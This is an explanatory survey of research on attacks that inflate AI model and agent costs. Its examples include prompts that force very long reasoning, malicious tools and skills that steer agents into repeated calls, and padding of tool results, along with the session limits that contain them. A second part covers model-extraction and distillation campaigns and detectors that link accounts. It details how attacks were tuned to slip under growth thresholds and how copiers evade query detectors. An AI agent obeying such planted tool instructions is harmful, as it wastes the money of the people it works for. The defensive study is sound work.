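*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) introduces an automated search for short prompts that cause very long answers. The attacker only needs to send prompts and read the replies. The search program represents a 20-token prompt as a small set of numbers, sends the prompt to the model, measures the length of the reply and adjusts the numbers to try to lengthen the next one. Using few numbers keeps the search manageable, because a model's full representation of a 100-token prompt can contain more than 400,000 numbers.

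The researchers tested eight models in mid-2025 and limited replies to 4,096 tokens. On four of the models, the search used only 10,000 tokens to find a prompt that produced a reply of that length. The other four took up to 100,000. A search cost about two cents on DeepSeek R1, ten cents on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 cents on one of OpenAI's reasoning models. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, 100,000 tokens would cost $4. Prompts found for one Llama-based model usually drew fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models, so an attacker may have to repeat the search when a company changes models, but searches are cheap enough that this is not much of an obstacle.

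Li and colleagues focused mainly on outages. They ran a small model on a server with four consumer graphics cards and sent it ten attack prompts a minute. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, and the server ran out of memory after about 80 prompts. Across their experiments, throughput fell to as little as 1 percent of normal. An attacker who calls a commercial API directly pays for the long answers, but if the attacker types the same prompt into a company's chatbot, the company pays. The researchers sent their prompts straight to the models, so the results might differ for an application that adds its own instructions.

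Limiting the length of each answer controls spending better than it protects the server. On the four-card machine, a limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. Only a limit of 128 tokens kept the service stable, and that is too short for most uses. But lowering the limit from 32,768 tokens to 1,024 cuts the maximum cost of an answer on Astra from $1.31 to $0.04.

Scheduling can keep a service running during an attack, but pausing a request saves no money if the model later finishes the answer. On a larger server, Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that pauses each request after 1,024 tokens so that others can run. It kept the service working against a single attacker, though it slowed honest requests for long answers and remained vulnerable to several attackers at once. The researchers also tried stopping answers that repeated the same four-token sequences. The server still collapsed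 after several tens of attack prompts, because the wording of the long answers varied enough to avoid detection.

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lengthens answers by making models reconsider them. It uses a 20-token prefix, found by search, that makes the model begin with a short expression of doubt, keep referring back to that expression and remain uncertain about what to write next. The main version of the attack needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it suits models that anyone can download.

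The effect depended heavily on the model. On a set of school mathematics problems, the attack lengthened a small DeepSeek model's average answer from 424 tokens to 13,346, making it 31.5 times as long. On the same problems, gpt-oss-20b's answers became 7.8 times as long and QwQ-32b's 3.3 times, though QwQ-32b already averaged 991 tokens without the attack. A version of the attack that does not need the model's internals made the small DeepSeek model's answers 18.5 times as long.

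The attack also reduced the small model's accuracy on the school problems from 99 to 70 percent, partly because some answers reached the length limit before giving a result. Miao and colleagues tested three methods of shortening a model's reasoning, but attacked answers were still 12 to 18 times their normal length, and accuracy fell further, to between 25 and 56 percent. In a separate test, a server receiving 20 requests a minute developed a backlog when only two of the 20 were attacks.

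Both attacks stand out if the company records the output tokens of each request, because a 13,000-token answer is unusual in an application that normally writes 400. The statistical tests for daily spending also work on the cost of a single request. A hard limit on output is simpler, and it caps the loss even if nobody is monitoring usage.

### Tools that keep an agent working

An output limit applies to each model response, but an agent can receive many responses during one task. Several research groups have therefore studied attacks through the tools agents use. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for exchanging requests and results.

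*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which a malicious tool withholds its result until the agent has called it several times. Each call must include a long list of numbers whose only purpose is to make the model write more. If the agent abbreviates the list, the tool returns an error and the agent must try again. After the last call, the tool returns the correct result, so the user may notice only a delay. The researchers used an automated search to find wording that kept agents following the procedure.

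The tests covered six models and 464 queries in a simulator. The largest increase was on Mistral Large, whose average output rose from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, a 658-fold increase. At Astra's output price, that would raise the cost per query from about a third of a cent to $2.29. The smallest increase was 66-fold. Agents followed the long procedure and still completed the task in 76 to 96 percent of cases, compared with task success rates of 84 to 100 percent using non-malicious tools. Monitors for unsafe or suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacks because nothing in the text was harmful. Limits on tokens and tool calls bounded the cost, but the attack usually used most of what they allowed.

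In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same procedure against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with commercial models. They put the attack in a "skill", a package of instructions and code that users install to give the agent a new ability. Because OpenClaw can run programs, the models often wrote a short script to generate the long list instead of writing it out each time. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced at most 1,273 output tokens in any of the three basic versions of the attack, compared with tens of thousands in the simulator.

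The task still became more expensive because the agent kept resending its growing history. The table gives the median cost of an ordinary request and of a request under the most demanding basic version.

| Model | Ordinary request | Under attack | Increase in input tokens | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 16.4 times | 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times | 2.9 times |
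| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.1 times | 5.4 times |

Claude did not return the expected result in this version of the attack, so the user would have paid a dollar for a failed task. The three basic versions multiplied input tokens by between 2.7 and 16.4. Another variant, which made the agent change one number in the list at each step, used more input than any of them. An earlier version of the study reported a six- to sevenfold increase, which other papers still quote.

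These dollar figures are upper bounds because Dong and colleagues did not subtract discounts for cached input. About 95 percent of Claude's input under attack came from the cache, compared with 85 percent in an ordinary request. If cached tokens cost a twentieth as much as new ones, as they do on Astra, a fivefold rise in Claude's input tokens would multiply the input cost by only about 2.5, ignoring the charge for storing text in the cache.

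A tool can also waste money without withholding a result. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built 14 simple tools whose outputs directed the agent to repeat a step, refine its work or take on a side task. Each instruction looked reasonable, but together they could lead the agent back to a tool it had already used. The researchers added these tools to the 44 ordinary tools of a coding agent and ran five models on seven programming problems. Total token use rose by a factor of 5.5 to 142.4. Some runs exhausted their computing budget without producing an answer.

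The highest total was 33.8 million tokens per problem, on GLM-4.6. At Astra's input prices, that many tokens would cost about $13.50 if all came from the cache and $270 if none did, so the token count alone is a poor predictor of the bill.

With a simpler agent, the increase reached 14.6 times. On a set of science questions, accuracy barely changed for most models while token use rose between 2.5 and 10.8 times, so a company that monitored only answer quality could have missed the attack. Lee and colleagues also suppressed words that prolong a model's reasoning, but the increase still reached 15.4 times in one case. Suppressing these words shortens individual steps but doesn't stop the agent from taking more of them.

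*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a software company that charges customers a flat fee and pays for its agent's model use. A malicious customer gets the agent to keep checking whether some background process has finished, even though the requested task is complete. In one test, the agent made 200 tool calls instead of five and stopped only because it reached its limit. API requests rose by as much as 94 times in the study. Because the customer pays a flat fee, only the software company has a financial reason to notice. Counting requests works against this attack if the company counts the calls in each task instead of the messages from each customer.

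### How an agent's history multiplies the cost

Because an agent resends its history, its total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. With a first prompt of P tokens and tool results of T tokens each, call number i sends P + (i − 1)T. Over N calls, P appears N times, and the tool results add 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) lots of T. That sum is N(N − 1)/2, which gives the total:

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

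If P and T are both 1,000 tokens and the agent makes 20 calls, the total is 20,000 + 190 × 1,000, or 210,000 tokens. The last call sends only 20,000 of them. Doubling the calls to 40 raises the total to 820,000, nearly four times as much.

At Astra's ordinary input price, the 20-call session costs $1.68. If the agent caches each new piece of text and reads it from the cache afterwards, the cost falls to about $0.28.

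The formula also shows how an attacker gains from padding a tool's results. If the attacker adds 1,000 tokens to each of the 19 results that later calls resend, the victim pays for 190,000 extra tokens, ten times what the attacker supplied. Padding early in the session costs the victim the most because more calls resend it. If the attacker can also get the agent to make 40 calls, the total rises to 1.6 million tokens.

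Zhang and colleagues tested the mechanism with GPT-5.5 and a three-page document search. In one session, they added about 400 tokens to only the first result, and each of the next three calls contained 404 to 407 extra tokens. When they padded every result, the extra input grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens. Removing the padding before each new call eliminated the increase, and the agent still completed the task. The experiment had only eight sessions, and two had token counts too erratic to use.

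The main experiment had 243 runs on six families of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are well behind today's best. Some runs were ordinary tasks, and the rest were attacks of six kinds: padding results by a roughly constant amount, changing the padding's format, sending the agent between several tools, starting with small results and then enlarging them, prompting the model to write more, and enlarging the results on a fixed schedule.

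The most extreme session, on Mistral Large, used 14,293 times as many input tokens in total as its first call. On Llama 3.3, by contrast, all nine sessions with constant padding ended within two turns, and total input averaged only 23 times that of the first call. The attack that began with small results kept Llama 3.3 working longer, and its total input averaged 386 times that of the first call. Attacks with more turns generally produced larger increases, as the formula predicts.

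List prices were available for 69 attack sessions and nine ordinary ones, from a set of 256 runs. Of the attack sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. No ordinary session cost more than $0.025. The difference is clear, but nine sessions are too few to establish how much ordinary use can cost, and they used a different task from the attacks.

### Why the amplification factors are not comparable

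The figure of 14,293 looks far worse than the others, mainly because Zhang and colleagues compared the whole session with its first call, not with the same session run without an attack. By that measure, the 20-call example scores 210 even though nobody attacked it. If its first prompt had 100 tokens instead of 1,000, the same session would score 1,920. In the study, ordinary runs had median scores between 1 and 55, depending on the model, and one run scored 209.

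| Study | What it counted | Comparison | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Output tokens in one answer | The same questions without the attack | 31.5 times at most |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per query | The same queries with an honest tool | 66–658 times |
| Lee and colleagues, coding agent | Input and output tokens | The same problems without the added tools | 5.5–142.4 times |
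| Dong and colleagues, basic versions | Input tokens over the whole task | A comparable ordinary request | 2.7–16.4 times |
| Yu and colleagues | API requests | The same service without an effective attack | 94 times at most |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens over the whole session | The first call in that session | 14,293 times at most |

Li and colleagues' main results give output as a share of the maximum length, not as a multiple of normal output. Even when two studies count the same thing, a shorter normal answer makes the increase look larger. The attack that multiplied Mistral Large's output by 658 produced fewer tokens than the one that multiplied Seed-32B's by 66, because Seed-32B normally wrote 15 times as much as Mistral Large.

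A company that pays the bill learns most by comparing the cost of the same task with and without the attack. Zhang and colleagues made one such comparison on tasks limited to four turns. After cache discounts, constant padding raised the cost by 25 percent with one provider and 31 percent with another. The attack did little financial harm when it could not lengthen the session, so it is sensible to limit the number of turns.

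### Four limits on an agent's session

The simplest way to stop an agent's history from growing is to delete old tool results, but the agent may need them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, using two providers. With deletion, the agents completed only two tasks on each provider. When a program replaced the old results with short summaries of the facts, they completed 10 on one provider and 11 on the other. In a related set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21 to 36 percent more than deleting or summarizing them. The tasks had only three tool steps, so the savings could be larger on longer tasks.

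Summaries do not limit how long an agent works, so Zhang and colleagues added four controls to the program that runs the agent. The program checks them before it returns a tool result to the model, and ends any session that has exceeded a limit. The researchers tested three settings.

| Control | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, per session / per turn | 20,000 / 8,000 | 50,000 / 20,000 | 200,000 / 100,000 |
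| Growth in input since the previous call | Over 5,000 tokens, or over 2 times the first call | Over 10,000 tokens, or over 3 times the first call | Over 50,000 tokens, or over 10 times the first call |
| Tool calls: consecutive turns / calls per turn / total calls | 3 / 2 / 10 | 5 / 3 / 15 | 10 / 5 / 30 |
| Cost of the session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth control has an extra condition so that a small increase after a very short prompt does not end the session. With p₁ as the input of the first call and Δ as the increase since the previous call, the moderate rule is:

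Δ > 10,000, or (Δ > 2,000 and Δ / p₁ > 3)

For example, if the first call has 1,000 tokens, a 3,500-token increase triggers the rule but a 1,500-token increase does not.

The controls cover different sources of cost. A tool that returns a very large result triggers the growth control. Many small results eventually reach the limit on tokens or tool calls. The cost limit also covers long answers from the model, which the other controls count only once those answers become part of later input.

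Each of the controls' three settings stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay test. Growth detection usually acted first. Without it, most types of attack continued until the fourth to sixth turn instead of the second or third. In a related test, a limit of 20,000 input tokens per turn also stopped the six types of attack, but it let through about a quarter of the recorded cost, compared with about 5 percent for a version of growth detection.

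Zhang and colleagues constructed seven more attacks because replaying old ones does not show what an attacker would do after learning the limits. They designed six of the seven to stay below the growth limit. One increased the input by 9,999 tokens a turn, one token below the moderate threshold, until it reached the limit on tokens per turn. Others made small additions over many calls until they reached the limit on tool calls. The most expensive attack used long model outputs and cost $0.105 before the controls stopped it. These were also offline calculations, so they do not cover every strategy a real attacker might try.

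In live tests, the controls stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call. The other two never reached the controls because a provider rejected their oversized requests. In a separate setup using Mistral's models, the controls stopped all ten attacks and let all 20 ordinary four-step tasks finish.

The extra half-cent in the constructed attack comes from checking the cost only after each call. With a more expensive model, the excess could be much larger. A 4,000-token answer from Astra costs $0.16, so a session that had spent just under $0.10 could finish at almost $0.26. Reserving the maximum cost before the call, as some gateways do, would prevent this.

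All four limits also reset with each new session. An attacker who could start 1,000 sessions a day and spend $0.105 in each would still cost the company $105 a day, so the company also needs caps for each user and account.

### Interruptions to honest work

At the moderate setting, growth detection wrongly stopped only two of 1,050 ordinary runs (0.19 percent), both of which had unusually small first prompts. The researchers wrote 210 tasks and ran each with five combinations of provider and model. No run lasted more than eight turns, and the tools returned simulated results, so the rate could differ for long tasks with real data. The other controls caused more problems than growth detection did.

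In one test, the moderate limit on consecutive tool calls stopped all 60 of the longer workflows at the sixth turn. These were legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps, such as reconciling data or debugging a program. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule to account for how quickly the agent's history was growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, although the $0.10 cost limit still stopped seven, and the full set of controls still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, the researchers had used the same workflows to design the new rule, so this was not an independent test.

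Another test used 24 workflows with ten steps each and turned off every control except the cost limit. With a fixed $0.10 budget, the agents completed 13 tasks and the limit stopped nine. In all nine, the agent had finished nine of the ten steps, so the company would have paid about ten cents for work it might not be able to use.

The researchers compared this with a staged budget that also started at $0.10 but rose to $0.13 after seven steps and $0.16 after all ten, leaving some money for the final answer. The program running the agent had to confirm the steps, so the agent could not get more money by claiming progress. With the staged budget, the agents completed 22 of the 24 tasks, and the limit stopped none.

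The staged budget also allowed the agents to spend up to 60 percent more, so this result does not prove that checking progress helped. A fixed budget of $0.13 or $0.16 might have worked equally well. The median session under the staged budget cost about $0.114, so many tasks needed slightly more than ten cents.

The order of the runs also affected the comparison. Eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed budget went first. The agents then read only 15 percent of their input from the cache, compared with about 43 percent when the fixed budget went second, which lowered the cost and left more room in the budget. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of checking progress from these differences. A fairer test would give both groups the same maximum and include attacks, to see whether withholding money until the agent made progress reduced the losses.

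The right cost limit depends on the model as well as the task. The 20-call session described earlier would exceed $0.10 on its fifth call at Astra's ordinary input price, even without an attack. A company that copied the study's moderate setting would stop much of its agents' normal work. It could instead record the cost of several hundred completed tasks of each type and set that type's limit above nearly all of those costs. It could set a higher limit for tasks where an interruption would waste hours of work.

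### How often developers include these limits

Zhang and colleagues also looked for such limits in public software for MCP tools and connections. They scanned 3,830 code repositories and read the full code of 95 chosen at random. Seventeen of the 95, or 18 percent, had at least one working safeguard against excessive use. Only one limited cost, and none combined all four types of control. Given the sample size, the true share with any safeguard could plausibly be from 12 to 27 percent.

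The audit is probably better evidence about tools than about the agents that use them. A tool can limit how often an agent calls it, but it normally has no access to the agent's full history or the model provider's charges. The researchers argue that the program running the agent should therefore enforce the limits. The maintainers of MCP's Python software gave the same reason for closing the researchers' report of the problem. An agent may have a spending limit even if none of its tools do, and the audit would also have missed limits that a company sets in its own configuration or gateway.

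## What spending reveals about attempts to copy a model

Copying a model through its API requires collecting its answers, so the cost depends on how many answers the copy needs. An attacker may need to spend only a few dollars to extract some of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. An AI company that distils a leading model into its own may send millions of requests.

### The price of a copy

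In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two commercial models. This layer converts an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be tens of thousands of scores, but they all come from the same h numbers, so they can vary in only h independent ways. An attacker who collects more than h sets of scores can work out h and then reconstruct the layer, apart from differences that do not affect the output.

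The researchers found that the hidden dimension was 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered the final layer for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered the hidden dimension and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. A $20 charge would not stand out on a business account, so a spending alert would not catch this attack. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

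One layer cannot answer questions by itself, and most copiers want a model that can. Distillation can also be cheap if the target is narrow. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), for example, describes copying commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search. It puts the API charges at about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for one from Cohere, and the whole project at under $300.

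Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured how much a very small language model learned from different numbers of answers. The model initially scored 3.5 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, and gained 7.5 percentage points from 1,000 answers, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. The answers came from a public dataset, but at 2,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, the three sets would cost $30, $90 and $300. A second model, which already had some mathematical skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and nothing more from 900.

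Copying a leading model's ability to write software or run as an agent takes far more data. The best evidence of how much comes from companies that say others have copied their models.

### The cost per account

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

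Anthropic did not say how many tokens the exchanges used or what they cost. If each exchange used 2,000 output tokens at $15 per million, it would have cost three cents. Each account would then have spent about $20, and all of them together about $480,000, as much as a large customer. A threshold for single accounts would have to be very low to catch $20, since Anthropic's lowest monthly cap is $500.

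Higher prices make little difference. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens, the total would be $1.28 million. If each request also carried 20,000 tokens of uncached input, as an agent's might, the total would reach $3.84 million, but each account would spend only $160.

Anthropic has since described larger campaigns. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At three cents each, those exchanges would cost about $4.5 million. 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Anthropic's June letter to two US senators, gives an earlier count.

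| Campaign, by Anthropic's count | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Estimated cost per account | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 670 | $20 | $480,000 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 1,150 | $35 | $864,000 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 | $26 | $90,000 |
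| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,820 | $85 | $23,000 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 270 | $8 | $12,000 |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | $1.70 | $9,000 |

The Zhipu figures assume that all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts, which Anthropic implies but does not state. The estimates also assume the same price and answer length for every campaign, so they are better for comparing accounts than for working out what anyone paid.

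Usage per account varied widely. On Alibaba's busiest day, the average account spent at a rate of nearly $800 a month, which could reasonably lead a provider to investigate a new account. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and saving at least some of the answers for training. This relay averaged fewer than six requests per account per day.

The copiers may have paid much less than list price. Anthropic says that the proxy services they use, also called transfer stations, open accounts with fake or stolen credit cards and often use stolen API keys, leaving the keys' owners to pay. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, says that companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.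 The subscription fee is the same however much of the allowance a team uses, so the provider's revenue from the account doesn't rise with use. The provider can still find heavy use by pricing the account's tokens at API rates.

All these figures come from the accuser. None of the three companies named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed, a trade publication, reported the accusations. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, questioned how much distillation helps, arguing that the benefits vary widely between capabilities and that most distillation is "rather benign" work, such as using a model to clean up existing data. This dispute affects estimates of the harm more than it affects detection, because the requests cost the same whether or not the copy turns out well.

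### What exposed the campaigns

Anthropic describes different evidence for each of the campaigns it disclosed in February. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic then used request metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the coordination harder to see, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

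Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and its servers while the campaign was still running, then compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In the Alibaba campaign, every request included the same added instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags. Khilar says this fixed prompt linked the accounts. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so finding a proxy network is not enough to identify the company behind a particular request.

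Google's best-documented case is a smaller campaign, described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the user's own language. Google's systems recognized the attack in real time. At three cents a prompt, 100,000 prompts would cost $3,000, an ordinary monthly bill for a business. Google says the extraction attempts it stopped came from researchers and private companies around the world.

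Neither company lists the amount spent among the signals that exposed a campaign, though they may monitor it without saying so. Anthropic does mention unusual volume, which is closely related to spending. The shared payment methods came from billing data, but they only showed who was paying.

### What a provider can test

The US agencies advise AI companies to monitor three patterns in usage or spending: the ratio of subscriptions to usage, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and throughput on the scale of a large business. They do not set thresholds for these patterns.

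A provider could divide the list-price value of an account's tokens by its subscription fee. An account that sends 860 three-cent requests a day uses about $774 worth of tokens in 30 days, so on a $100 subscription the ratio is 7.7. Some honest developers would also reach that ratio, so it is more useful for deciding which accounts to examine first than for deciding which to ban.

The second test compares spending with the account's age. A new customer usually has to build and test its application before it has many users, while a copier can start at full speed with a finished program. A customer moving a busy application from another provider can also start at full speed, but should be able to explain the move.

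A provider can also compare an account's activity with its stated purpose. Anthropic said in February that copiers most often exploited the routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, and that it had strengthened verification for them. If a teacher's account sends coding tasks all night through the school holidays, the provider has reason to check it even if the bill is small.

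Steady use near a limit can distinguish a program from a person. Someone who works 40 hours a week is active for at most 24 percent of the week's 168 hours, while a program can run for all of them. A provider could count the hours in which an account uses more than 90 percent of its rate limit. This count would flag a busy account like those in the Alibaba campaign if the account's limit were low enough, but it would not flag an account in Moonshot's relay.

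MiniMax's sudden change of model suggests a test that providers could run on groups of accounts. Many honest customers try a new model on release day, so the provider would have to look for groups that move a much larger share of their spending to it than other customers do.

All these tests become stronger when the provider can link accounts. If cᵢ is the spending of account i, the total for a linked group G is:

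C = Σ cᵢ, for every account i in G

Suppose a spending alert triggers at $1,000. An account that spends $20 won't trigger it, but 50 such accounts will if the provider adds their spending together. Fifty accounts are only 0.2 percent of the 24,000 in the February disclosure, so the provider can learn that it has a large hidden customer long before it finds most of that customer's accounts.

Shared payment details are the obvious way to link a copier's accounts, but copiers can avoid them. Alibaba's first pool used virtual cards, disposable email addresses and internet connections that appeared to come from private homes. Linking accounts can also overstate a copier's spending. One proxy network in the February disclosure ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests, so its total would have included both.

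Similar prompts can link accounts without relying on payment information. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of accounts.

### Linking accounts by timing

When someone copying a model spreads requests over many API keys, software called a dispatcher chooses a key for each request. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, shows that this choice leaves traces in when requests start and end.

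Suppose eight programs share 40 keys, and each program waits for an answer before sending its next request. At most eight requests are ever in progress. When one key goes quiet, another soon becomes busy, so the total hardly changes. If 40 unrelated customers held the keys, the total would rise and fall much more. Khilar compares the two with a ratio:

R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on key i, N is the total across all keys, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. The ratio is about 1 for unrelated keys. It is lower for keys used in turn, because a rise on one key offsets a fall on another.

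The method works best when another alarm has already identified part of the campaign. Khilar started with 20 percent of a group's keys and ranked all the others by how closely their timing matched that of the starting keys. With 20 minutes of traffic, a randomly chosen key from the group ranked above a randomly chosen outside key 92 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the dispatcher. The tests included a live system with 742 keys and records of up to 3,069 real accounts. Khilar also found two apparent relays in the real records, one with 46 accounts and the other with 56.

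Searching without any known accounts was much less successful. It failed to find artificial groups that Khilar added to the real records, which used their keys in rotation. A copier can also avoid detection by giving each program its own key. This doesn't reduce throughput if each key's limit is generous, but in Khilar's tests it cut throughput to between 55 and 61 percent when limits were tight and the copier could run few programs at once.

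A provider can test a suspected link between accounts by slowing a group of them at random times and checking whether the work moves elsewhere. In Khilar's simulations, this 12-week test exposed every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, but it also implicated an honest team with automatic backup accounts in 82 to 98 percent of runs.

### Detectors that examine the queries

Researchers have also tried to detect copying from the queries alone. Older methods such as PRADA (2019) look for a single account with an unusual pattern of queries. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that a copier can get around these defences by splitting the queries among many accounts that each look normal.

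Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, examined batches of 1,500 queries that could come from any number of accounts. Their detector converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the batch with past queries from honest users. With S as the average similarity between two sets of queries, the difference is:

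D = S(batch, batch) + S(past, past) − 2 × S(batch, past)

If the batch resembles past traffic, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. D is larger if many queries in the batch resemble each other but not past queries. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold by comparing batches of legitimate queries with each other, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

The table gives the share of batches that set off an alarm, averaged over 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic.

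| Detector | No attack queries | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Five percent of a batch is 75 queries, which would cost $2.25 at three cents each, too little for any practical spending test to detect. However, much of the normal traffic in these tests came from narrow collections such as film reviews and news articles, while real customers ask about far more varied subjects.

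Khilar tried the same test on a large public collection of real chatbot conversations. The simulated campaign used 50 accounts to send about 1,640 mathematics queries a week, which would cost about $49, or $1 per account. The test caught the campaign in 60 percent of weeks but raised false alarms in 11.6 percent of weeks without a campaign. Khilar's own detector, which looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests, caught it in 93 percent of weeks and raised false alarms in 0.7 percent. Detectors that judged each account separately caught it in no more than 1 percent of weeks.

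Khilar then tested three versions of the group detector on 17 later weeks, without changing their settings. The three versions caught the simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of cases. When half of each account's queries were real users' prompts, two versions caught nothing. The third, which measures how an account differs from normal users but not by how much, still caught 50 to 96 percent.

Disguising a campaign made it less useful to the copier. Adding real users' prompts reduced the small model's improvement by 24 to 48 percent, because those prompts taught it no mathematics. Campaigns that evaded every detector kept at most 42 percent of the improvement. These results come from one small model and one set of problems, so they do not show what a large laboratory would lose by disguising its campaign.

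A provider can use a query detector to start linking accounts. When Khilar's first detector raised an alarm, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. The provider could use payment records or timing to look for the rest, then add up the spending across the linked accounts.

The detectors have not worked at a realistic scale. Copiers held between 14 and 50 percent of the accounts in Khilar's main tests. At 2.5 percent or less, no version was both accurate and free of frequent false alarms. A group of 24,000 accounts would exceed that share only if the provider had fewer than 960,000 active accounts. A copier who increased activity slowly also distorted the detector's baseline for normal traffic, which cut the best version's detection rate from 98 to 32 percent.

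A relay may be impossible to recognize from its queries alone, because real people wrote them. If its accounts send the same mix of requests as ordinary users, any rule that flags them will also flag ordinary users. Moonshot's relay would therefore be hard to find from its queries or its spending per account, but Anthropic had other evidence, including metadata.

### The cost of turning copiers away

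On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence of a 90 to 99 percent reduction in the data that copiers collect (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more specific measure, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", so copiers may still be collecting ordinary answers.

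Claude's reasoning is especially valuable for training. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a test of fixing software, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Summaries therefore reduce a copy's value but leave much of it. *DistillGuard* (2026) similarly found that most defences that alter a model's output gave limited protection.

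Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack. At the average rate on Alibaba's busiest day, an account would send about 70 requests in two hours, worth about $2. Detecting an attack that quickly requires information other than a monthly bill.

Two of Anthropic's measures affect spending. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. Charging makes experiments more expensive, but Zhipu, Xiaomi or any other copier with a large budget could still afford them. When a copier uses a stolen key, the key's owner pays for the blocked requests too. Honest customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a company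 sending a million legitimate requests would pay for 1,000 that were wrongly blocked.

How much such measures help depends partly on the copier's resources. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that a defence can look effective or useless depending on what researchers assume about how many queries an attacker can make, what data they already have and how they use the API. A spending limit affects only the number of queries. It would hinder a company that can open 24,000 accounts less than a student with $300.

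Providers also lose money by enforcing these rules. Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing copiers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $200,000 if all were cached input and $40 million if all were output. Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing is easier, because copiers are paying customers. A provider's sales team might welcome growth that its security team should investigate.

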